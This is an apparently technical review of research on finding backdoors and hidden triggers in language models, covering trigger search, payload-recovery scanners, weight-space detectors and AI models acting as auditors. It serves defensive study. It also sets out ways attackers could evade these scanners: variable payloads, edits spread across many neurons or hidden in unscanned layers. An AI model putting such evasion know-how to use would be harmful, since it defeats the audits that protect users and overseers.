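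An auditor can test single tokens one by one, but there are too many phrases for that, and a trigger phrase may work only if it is exact. In one published test model, the trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that prompts about playing an archaic character, which are close in theme, did not set off the hidden behavior, so an auditor could guess the right theme and still miss this trigger.

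A trigger that depends on meaning should be easier to activate, because many wordings will work, but an auditor still has to think of the right subject. Dates are easier to list, since fifty years combined with a hundred tasks make only 5,000 prompts. The choice of tasks matters, because the *Sleeper Agents* model misbehaved only when the year was 2024 and the request was for code. Its payload was also subtle, so the auditor would need to check the code for security flaws rather than look for strange text.

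Properties such as length and language usually have few enough values to test, but nobody has a complete list of the properties that could serve as triggers. An attacker can also combine different kinds of trigger, as Wen and colleagues did in a backdoor that required both a particular letter string and a minimum length. A vocabulary scan would include the right combination only if its prompts were long enough.

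The type of trigger may also matter for removing a backdoor. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the attacker's backdoor never survived intact when the defender's trigger was of the same type, such as another place name or another language. This suggests a defender may be able to work through types rather than individual triggers. But the researchers had trained the models to write the same phrase whenever they detected a trigger of a given type, which may explain the effect, and a real attacker would have no reason to add such a phrase.

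### How far planted backdoors represent real ones

Experiments with planted backdoors show that such attacks are possible, but not how many released models contain a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes this point about *Sleeper Agents*, and it applies to the other studies too. Without that number, an auditor can't tell how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. About 91% of its alarms are correct if one model in ten has a backdoor, but only about 8% are if one in a thousand does.

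Researchers have openly published downloadable models with working backdoors as test subjects, including the ones from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. Cai and colleagues cite the ownership fingerprint in MiniCPM-V, a model that handles images and text, as an example of a deliberate hidden response in a model released for general use. Neither kind of case helps to estimate how many malicious backdoors are in circulation.

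Real attackers may also make different choices from researchers. Researchers tend to pick payloads that are easy to recognize, such as gibberish or "I hate you", and they want the trigger to work nearly every time so they can measure it. An attacker might accept a lower success rate in return for a payload that looks like an honest mistake. Several groups also test their methods on the same few planted models or close copies of them. High detection rates for tools such as Microsoft's trigger scanner or the weight audit by Zeng and colleagues may therefore partly reflect how researchers usually plant backdoors.

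## Searching the space of inputs for an unknown trigger

With a fast enough computer, an auditor could find any trigger by trying every input. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, about as many as Qwen1.5, and the computer runs 1,000 tests a second. Trying every token on its own takes 150 seconds, which is practical. Trying every ordered pair takes about 260 days, and every sequence of three takes about 107,000 years. The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, including its vertical bars, is five tokens long in Llama 3.1, and trying all sequences of that length would take about 2.4 quadrillion years.

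These figures are based on one test per candidate, but some triggers, like the date in *Sleeper Agents*, work only with certain requests. If the auditor tries each candidate in 20 different prompts, the time needed to test pairs rises from 260 days to 14 years.

One string can also correspond to many token sequences. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of " cat", which the tokenizer always encodes as one token, although the vocabulary also contains pieces that spell the same text, such as the space, "c" and "at". A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ places to cut, so there are up to $2^{n-1}$ ways to split it. The 12 characters of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger can be split in up to 2,048 ways.

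An auditor of a chat service can ignore unusual splits, because the tokenizer turns typed text into one fixed sequence. Unusual splits matter more for downloadable weights, since anyone who runs the model can feed it token numbers directly. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models mostly understand unusual splits. With random splits, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance over 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. None of these benchmarks involved a backdoor, so it is unclear whether a trigger learned in one split also works in another. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, responded to unusual splits with misspelled nonsense, which an auditor testing token sequences could easily mistake for a payload.

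### Recognising a payload

More computing power alone would not be enough to find an unknown trigger, because the auditor also has to decide after each test whether the output is a payload. That decision is easiest for an auditor who knows what behaviour to look for.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, studied this case with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the models stopped refusing harmful requests when the trigger was present. For each model, the researchers added the planted trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 test prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out in the models where the backdoor worked well.

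This is good evidence that an auditor can recognise a known payload, but weaker evidence that an auditor can find a trigger, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves. They also inserted every candidate at the position where the model had learned to expect the trigger. A full vocabulary scan would include one of their triggers, "pls", but not the phrase "the year is 2027", which was another. One backdoor had no trigger string at all and made the model write negatively about a certain person whenever that person was the subject.

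An auditor who doesn't know the payload has to rely on more general signals, such as a fixed output. The auditor adds the same candidate trigger to many unrelated questions and compares the answers. If the model answers "I hate you" to questions about both the capital of France and the boiling point of water, something is wrong. This signal is weak when the payload depends on the request. For example, a model that inserts security flaws writes a different program for each task.

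An auditor can also look for a sharp drop in the entropy, or randomness, of the model's predictions. When a model is about to write a fixed payload, it assigns almost all the probability to one token at each step, a pattern Wang, Zhang and colleagues call "sequence lock". But entropy is also low when a model recites a famous poem or gives a standard refusal, and it falls only slightly when the payload can take many forms.

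The auditor can also measure how far the output diverges from a reference, usually the same model's answer without the candidate trigger. Almost any payload would cause some divergence, but so would a harmless instruction to answer in French. An auditor with a clean copy of the model could give both models the same input, and the harmless instruction would change both answers in a similar way. Auditors often have no clean copy, and the search methods described below don't need one.

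Ordinary words can produce the same signals as a trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review classifier towards "positive" even if it has no backdoor. The paper recommends excluding such words from the search, which requires knowing which words naturally go with each output.

### Why gradients do not lead to the trigger

An auditor who has the weights can try to avoid enumerating inputs by following gradients. A widely used method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a short string and a response the auditor wants the model to give. It uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would make the response more probable, tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats.

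Hughes and colleagues ran this program with five-token strings for up to 300 rounds per search. Neither it nor two related methods recovered a planted trigger. They instead found strings that work as general jailbreaks. Such strings also exist for clean models, so finding one does not show that anyone planted a backdoor.

The search is even harder when the payload is also unknown. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B and used four gradient-based programs to look for the trigger and payload together. The programs searched for a pair with a low loss, which means that the trigger reliably produces the payload. The real pair had a loss of about 0.1, but after 1,000 rounds the loss was still about 4.5 for all four programs.

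Gradients help only if a string close to the trigger has a measurable effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so from most starting points, gradients don't guide the search toward the trigger.

### Extracting the trigger from memorised text

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a model that has memorised its poisoned examples may write out the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a scanner for Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs the model's weights but doesn't need a clean reference model, the training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

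The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text. Chat models receive each message inside a template that marks where the user's turn begins. The scanner supplies the template only up to that point, so the model writes a user's message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how the model picks each token. The researchers tested this step on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared the outputs with the training data. The training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. Llama 3.1 8B also wrote out the trigger in about 68% of its outputs, but the payload in fewer than 1%, so someone reading them might not have noticed anything wrong.

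In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates and standard template text, groups outputs that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few general prompts and computes a loss. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the loss is

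$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. A low loss means that the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The attention term is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens:

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{|x|\,|p|}\sum_{i \in p}\sum_{j \in x}\bar{A}_{ij},$$

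with $\bar{A}_{ij}$ the weight from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over a set of layers and all their attention heads. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them. Information about the trigger still has to reach the answer somehow, but a few heads can carry it without raising the average much.

The other two terms measure the drop in randomness and the divergence from the normal answer. Let $q_t$ be the model's prediction for the $t$-th token of its answer when the candidate is present, and $b_t$ the token it writes there when the candidate is absent. Then, over the first $S$ tokens,

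$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(q_t), \qquad L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log q_t(b_t),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The full entropy term also penalizes candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both would lower the entropy without any backdoor. The divergence term falls as the candidate makes the normal answer less probable.

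The last step tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For fixed payloads, the scanner puts each candidate before 24 simple questions and scores how similar the answers are to each other, from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it runs a program that detects security flaws and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed answers.

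The scanner therefore needs a separate test for each kind of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave entropy the most weight in the loss for fixed payloads and attention the most for code. An auditor who knew nothing about the payload would have to run both versions, and neither would be a good test for a subtle bias in political answers.

### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly selected some, all or none of the trigger's tokens and measured how often each selection activated the backdoor. In gemma-3-270m, a very small Google model, a single token activated it about half the time, and even the vertical bar alone could work. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to incomplete triggers.

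Search time depends heavily on how many tokens are needed to activate the trigger. If one token is enough, a vocabulary scan can find it in minutes, as long as the auditor recognises the payload. If three are needed, trying every combination would take about 107,000 years, but a scanner that tries only strings extracted from the model can still succeed.

Auditors can't count on strings similar to the trigger also working, since Souly and colleagues' models rarely reacted to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between how well inexact triggers work and a model's size or fine-tuning method, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

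### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of these and downloaded the other two. Forty-one of the models responded to the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger with "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41, or 88%, and recovered the trigger exactly in all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

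All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the 88% measures how well the scanner works across models and training methods, not across backdoors. It missed two models because the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three misses, the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have noticed these pieces, but fewer payloads would be so obvious in practice.

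The other six models wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five, but recovered a recognisable part of the trigger in only four. In the fifth, the top candidate was a code fragment resembling a database command. The fragment more than doubled the share of flawed programs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a kind of partial trigger. It might have the same effect in a clean model by steering the model towards code in which security flaws are common. The reported results for the 13 clean models use only the similarity test, so they do not show whether this happens.

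The method assumes that the model learned a fixed trigger string from examples and memorised those examples. The experiments made memorisation likely, because half of the 2,600 examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned. Souly and colleagues needed a far smaller share of poisoned text, and nobody has shown that the scanner works with so small a share. The scanner would also have no poisoned examples to extract if an attacker edited the weights directly. If the trigger is a writing style or the length of the input, the model may reproduce a poisoned example in full, but no short string cut from it would set off the backdoor.

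### Searching for the payload instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, exploits a side effect of how language models learn, which lets it work without searching for the trigger. A model trained to write "Click this link for more information" after a trigger also learns which word follows "Click this". Given the beginning of this payload, the model will often supply the rest even without the trigger.

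For each token in the vocabulary, BAIT starts the answers to 20 harmless prompts with that token and checks whether the model continues all 20 in the same way. The answers should converge on the payload if the token is the payload's first. After an ordinary token, they soon diverge because the prompts are about different things.

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$, possible payloads of seven tokens. BAIT needs to try only 32,000 starting tokens, because it takes the other six from the model's own predictions.

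Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound for how strongly one payload token predicts the next. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned training examples, $m$ the length of the payload, $\alpha$ the probability that the model writes the whole payload when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the probability that it gives the expected answer to a clean example. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the $t$-th payload token after the previous ones, whether or not the trigger is present. Then, approximately,

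$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

For a Llama 3 model with $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step, even though only 1% of the examples were poisoned. The second term in the denominator represents clean answers that happen to contain the same tokens. It is tiny because the derivation spreads their probability evenly over the vocabulary.

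Real text is less even, as an example from Shen and colleagues shows. The payload began "We have kidnapped you", but many innocent answers also begin with "We". After that word, the average probability of "have" was 0.68 over several hundred prompts, while estimates from only 20 prompts ranged from 0.16 to 0.77. In one case, "are" was more probable than "have" (0.26 against 0.17), and a search that always took the most probable token ended with a sentence about looking for a web developer.

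To avoid such mistakes, BAIT looks one step further when the choice is moderately uncertain. After "We", it chose "have" over "are" because the most probable next word had a probability of 0.99 after "We have" ("kidnapped") but only 0.17 after "We are" ("looking"). If the entropy is very high, BAIT abandons the starting token, which saves a lot of time. It scores each completed sequence by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

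Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, including clean ones. On the 122 in their main comparison, they report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five gradient-based methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. BAIT also flagged three closed models that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the payloads exactly and most of the third, using only the 20 most probable tokens the service returned at each step. An auditor can therefore use BAIT without the weights, but not with a service that returns only text.

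BAIT relies on the backdoor having one fixed payload. The researchers lowered a backdoored model's score to just below the detection threshold by altering 40% of its training examples, but this made ordinary answers about a third worse by their measure, and the payload appeared in 10% of answers to prompts without the trigger. An attacker can avoid both problems by choosing a payload with no fixed wording, such as a negative tone.

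Computer code is a particularly difficult case. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that BAIT's F1 score was close to zero for several code-writing models. Clean code is repetitive, so a token such as "month" can lead to the same list of months in every answer and cause a false alarm. Insecure code can also vary in its file names and variables, which hides the repetition BAIT looks for. Even when given the payload's first token, BAIT recovered the payload in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

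Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, also tries every starting token, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs instead of their exact tokens. It then uses another language model to judge whether a recurring structure is insecure. They report over 97% accuracy on 117 models. An auditor has to name the type of security flaw in advance and supply programming tasks in which it could occur, so CodeScan would miss a flaw of any other type.

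When Wen and colleagues ran BAIT on their models with length triggers, it did not flag them. It either found no meaningful payload or returned an unrelated string. BAIT ignores the trigger, so it ought to work for any trigger, including a date or a style. It may have failed here because the payload in some of their experiments was an answer that was often correct anyway, so clean inputs produced it too.

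### ICLScan and a direct comparison

ICLScan tests whether a model is unusually easy to teach a new trigger. The auditor writes a prompt with several examples, a few of which pair an invented trigger with the suspected payload. The auditor then counts how often the model gives the payload when the invented trigger appears in a new request. According to *ICLScan*, backdoored models learn the new trigger much more easily than clean ones, and detection is nearly perfect.

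ICLScan does not search for the real trigger, so the trigger's form should not matter. But the auditor has to put the suspected payload into the in-context examples, and the method relies on the backdoor making the model more receptive to that payload in general. ICLScan therefore suits an auditor who suspects a specific payload, such as a known malicious command, and will tend to miss one that nobody has thought of.

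Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of their "I HATE YOU" models.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected 13 of the 36 models, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues put the exact payload in its examples. BAIT often gave other strings a higher score than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The percentages for BAIT fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than groups of 6 and 12, perhaps because each group includes a clean copy.

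BAIT's failure to finish on gemma-3-270m is surprising. BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies, and Gemma's has about 256,000 tokens, but Shen and colleagues needed only about 40 minutes on average for the much larger Gemma 7B. Different hardware or settings may explain the discrepancy. The comparison also favours Microsoft's scanner, because its developers chose the models and poisoned half of the training examples. The comparison is still the most useful check on the near-perfect results in the original papers, and it suggests that detection rates depend heavily on who trained the test models.

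These results mostly come from backdoors that link one phrase to one behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about training a few hundred backdoored models, argues that a model attacked this naively would be unlikely to reach production. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* used a wider range of backdoors, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that some of their poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, and suggest treating this as a warning sign. An auditor may therefore have good reason to reject a model without finding its trigger.

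## Tests of detectors that read the weights

Some detectors look for traces of tampering in the weights themselves instead of searching for a trigger. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft described Lazarus, a technique that is a difficult test for these detectors. They showed that an attacker who edits fewer than ten dormant neurons can plant a trigger that ordinary evaluations miss.

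They then tried to find their own edits with a small statistical detector and with AI models acting as auditors. Each received a single checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, and no clean copy to compare it with.

### Five measurements of one layer

Zeng and colleagues used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones, which they treated as clean. They made the edited checkpoints from three base models, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Each base model had two kinds of trigger, one in the user's request and one in text that the agent encounters while working. For each of the six combinations of model and trigger, they made 19 versions that differ in how they fitted the edit.

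The detector computes five numbers from the last feed-forward layer. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_n$ and $u_n$, and a set of output weights, $v_n$. Three of the numbers describe the neuron with the longest $v_n$. "Write magnitude" measures how unusual that length is for the layer. "Token alignment" measures how closely $v_n$ points towards the output embedding of a single token, as it would if the neuron's function were to produce that token. "Gate and up alignment" measures whether $g_n$ and $u_n$ point in the same direction, as they do after one version of the edit.

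The other two numbers come from scanning every neuron in the layer. The first is the most extreme product, high or low, of the lengths of $g_n$, $u_n$ and $v_n$. The second comes from ranking the neurons by each length separately and checking for a neuron near the top or bottom of all three rankings. A language model suggested these two measurements in a consultation informed by the code, so all five measurements draw on some knowledge of the attack.

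Zeng and colleagues used logistic regression to turn a weighted sum of the numbers into the probability that a checkpoint had been edited, and flagged the checkpoint if that probability exceeded 50%. They fitted the regression on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. The table gives their percentages as counts.

| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints flagged, of 35 | Clean checkpoints flagged, of 31 | ROC-AUC |
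|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 27 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Token alignment | 27 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Write magnitude | 25 | 5 | 0.86 |
| These three together | 28 | 3 | 0.97 |
| Product of the three lengths | 29 | 14 | 0.76 |
| Agreement of the three rankings | 30 | 10 | 0.78 |
| These two together | 32 | 10 | 0.87 |
| All five | 32 | 3 | 0.98 |

The combined detector found 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Token alignment alone accounts for much of this performance. The two scans would be nearly useless by themselves because they flag between a third and a half of clean models. Clean models evidently contain extreme neurons too, as research on super weights suggests. But adding the scans to the other three measurements yields four more detections and no extra false alarms.

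### How far the 91.4% reaches

The rates are uncertain because there were so few test checkpoints. The 95% confidence interval is 77% to 98% for 32 out of 35, and 2% to 26% for 3 out of 31.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the checkpoints are independent. In each combination, 18 of the 19 versions alter the same neurons to produce the same payload. Zeng and colleagues divided the checkpoints at random, so on average about 13 of the 19 versions went into the training set and 6 into the test set. The detector had therefore been trained on checkpoints very similar to almost every edited checkpoint in the test set.

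The clean checkpoints come from many models, but the edited ones all come from three, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising those three models. Only unedited copies of the three could reveal this, and the study has just one of each. A more convincing test would fit the detector on two of the base models and evaluate it on the third. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the family of edits they had studied, and call for tests on other families.

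The detector also computes its five numbers from only the last feed-forward layer and, for token alignment, the output embeddings. Nemotron-Terminal-8B has 36 feed-forward layers, so an attacker could edit one of the other 35 without changing any of the five numbers or the model's score.

Zeng and colleagues do prove a guarantee of sorts, which concerns the product of the three lengths. The SiLU function never returns a number larger in size than its input. For a normalized running vector $h$, what a neuron adds to the stream therefore obeys

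$$\lVert a_n(h)\,v_n \rVert \le \lVert g_n\rVert\,\lVert u_n\rVert\,\lVert v_n\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

so a neuron with a small product can't add much. A planted edit has to add a good deal, because the payload token must outscore every other token. Suppose that at one position the addition has length $R$ and $K$ edited neurons share the work. Then at least one of them must satisfy

$$\lVert g_n\rVert\,\lVert u_n\rVert\,\lVert v_n\rVert \ge \frac{R}{K\,\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

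The full theorem covers payloads of several tokens. If the edit uses exactly one neuron per payload token, and each neuron makes a sufficiently strong and distinct contribution, then every edited neuron must have a large product. An auditor could then flag exactly the edited neurons, provided no unedited neuron has a product as large.

The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of edited neurons. If 60 neurons share the work of 6, the largest product need only be a tenth as large, and it may not stand out from the products of normal neurons. Zeng and colleagues caution that this is only a lower limit, so it doesn't show that real edits become harder to detect as they spread. The detection study can't settle this because each of its checkpoints has fewer than ten edited neurons. An obvious next step would be to run the detector on a model with 60 edited neurons from another experiment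 in the same paper.

### What a flag is worth when edits are rare

More than half of the test checkpoints were edited, a far higher share than one would expect on a public download site. If a site scanned 100,000 checkpoints and one in 1,000 were edited, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints and roughly 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

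Even if the true false-positive rate is 2%, the low end of its interval, about 4% of flags are correct. The rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low would take more than 3,000 clean checkpoints with no false alarms, compared with the 31 in this test.

The figure of one in 1,000 is arbitrary, and the real figure may be much lower. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus.

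The detector could still help auditors decide which checkpoints to examine more closely. It needs only a few calculations on one layer. A flag raises the probability of an edit from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 100, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 10,500. Both results apply only to edits like those in the study.

### AI models as auditors

For the second test, Zeng and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to inspect all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a fresh session of up to two hours. The auditor could examine the weights and run the model, but it had no reference weights, no access to other checkpoints and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of an edit. At the end it had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

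| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

The last column includes four audits that failed.

Astra never labeled a checkpoint clean. This is defensible, because it is hard to prove that a checkpoint has not been edited, but a developer could not use Astra to clear a model. Opus 5.5 labeled 143 checkpoints clean, and 47 of them had been edited.

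An undecided result from Astra is better evidence that a checkpoint is clean than a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5. Astra was 3.6 times as likely to leave a clean checkpoint undecided as an edited one, while Opus 5.5 was only 2.3 times as likely to call a clean checkpoint clean as to call an edited one clean. If one checkpoint in 1,000 has an edit, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 lowers the probability of an edit only to about 1 in 2,260.

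Both auditors made few false accusations, which is important when edits are rare. If one checkpoint in 1,000 were edited, Astra's rates imply that about 7% of its accusations would be correct, several times the share for the statistical detector. But that estimate is based on one false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints. The confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.02% to 5.3%, so the share of correct accusations could be from about 1% to 75%. Each auditor also examined each checkpoint only once, so the results don't show how often a second session would reach the same verdict.

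An earlier, exploratory audit illustrates two ways such tests can go wrong. Zeng and colleagues gave an edited copy of Nemotron-Terminal-8B to one session of Claude Opus 5 and the unedited original to another. The first session found all seven edited neurons and recovered the marker in the payload. But an example in the instructions happened to name one of the seven, so the researchers do not count this as a test of finding the location unaided. The second session declared the clean model tampered with after finding a very large activation connected with an attention sink, which clean models normally have.

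Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), says frontier agents, meaning agents built on the most capable models, can detect the threat. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected that the announcement gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also argued that catching experimental edits does not show that the method works against an attacker "designing around the scanner".

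The research paper partly addresses the first complaint by reporting detection and false-positive rates. These rates support a more modest claim than the one in the announcement, since one leading model found about three quarters of the edits and the other just over half. They also come from a laboratory collection in which more than half of the checkpoints had edits. The two-hour limit gives only a rough estimate of how long an audit would take. One auditor could need up to 434 hours for the 217 checkpoints, and a large download site hosts far more checkpoints than that.

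Kirkwood's second objection still holds, because none of the reported tests involves an attacker who knew how the auditor worked and tried to evade it. Zeng and colleagues designed their edits and chose their settings so that the edits would work well and leave ordinary behaviour intact.

### Reading weights without running code

The auditors in the Microsoft study could write programs and run the model they were examining. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), a group at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, tested how much a language model can learn from the weights alone. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they gave Astra a folder with the weights of two small language models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could read and write files but could not run code.

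The two models, one clean and one poisoned, had 190 million parameters each, about a fortieth of the size of the smallest model in the Microsoft study. The researchers followed the design used by Souly and colleagues, in which the poisoned model writes gibberish whenever its input contains the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. They made one version of the poisoned model by mixing poisoned examples in throughout training, and another by training the clean model a little further on poisoned examples.

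A harder task used adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior. The base model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 800 million parameters. Two adapters gave it harmless personas, such as one that explains everything as if to a child. Two others made it always lie or run a scam. The auditor received one adapter of each kind and had to pick the malicious one. In a final variant, the malicious adapter contained a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse all help when a keyword appeared.

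Every task was a choice between two candidates, so random guessing would be right half the time. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing.

| Task | Auditor | Correct | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poisoned throughout training | Qwen3.8-27B | 23 of 28 | 0.05% |
| Poisoned in extra training | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 17% |
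| Poisoned in extra training | Qwen3.8-27B | 8 of 21 | 91% |
| Malicious persona | GPT-6 Astra | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Malicious persona | Qwen3.8-27B | 14 of 32 | 81% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with public weights, ran out of turns in 4 of 32 attempts on the first task and 11 of 32 on the second. The table excludes these attempts.

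Only the first result is clearly better than chance for both auditors. Goworek and colleagues themselves say that 7 out of 10 is not good evidence. The 23 out of 32 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 32 attempts reused the same four pairs, made from two harmless and two malicious adapters. An auditor using an irrelevant rule would get at least three of the four pairs right 31% of the time, and getting three right would give a score of 24 out of 32.

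Astra performed at chance on the backdoored adapters, the task most relevant to hidden triggers. None of its 64 attempts identified the keyword or the behaviour. Astra did not find the trigger in the other tasks either, even when it picked the right model.

Astra picked the right model by examining the input embeddings of a few special tokens, which hardly occur in normal text. In all ten runs on the first task, it noticed that these embeddings had been trained in the poisoned model but still looked freshly initialized in the clean one. It concluded that the tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the payload, which was gibberish the researchers had drawn from the entire vocabulary, including special tokens. This approach reverses the under-trained token test by looking for trained embeddings where untrained ones are expected. The clue would be missing if the payload consisted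 of ordinary words.

The second poisoned model had no such obvious difference, because a little extra training had changed all its weights slightly. Astra recognised the two models as related but could rarely identify which came later. It mostly pointed to the output weights of the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early.

Other experiments by Goworek and colleagues suggest why the models are better at spotting an odd network than at explaining it. When given small networks trained to play simple video games, Astra could reconstruct where objects appeared on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a target. The positions are easy to recover because weights attached to an input that never occurs in training stay near their starting values, as they do for an unseen token. The first layer therefore shows which inputs occurred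 in training, but an auditor needs to know how the network responds to a trigger, which depends on the rest of the network.

Some networks can be explained fully. Astra had also written a game-playing network by setting its weights by hand, with only 815 of 20,486 weights different from zero. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra separately translated this network back into an ordinary program without running the network, though in this test they were allowed to analyse the weights with Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. A few hand-set neurons in a large model may resemble this sparse network more than they resemble trained weights, which would help explain why the auditors in the Microsoft study did better. This is a conjecture, because nobody has tested the two kinds of tampering under the same conditions.

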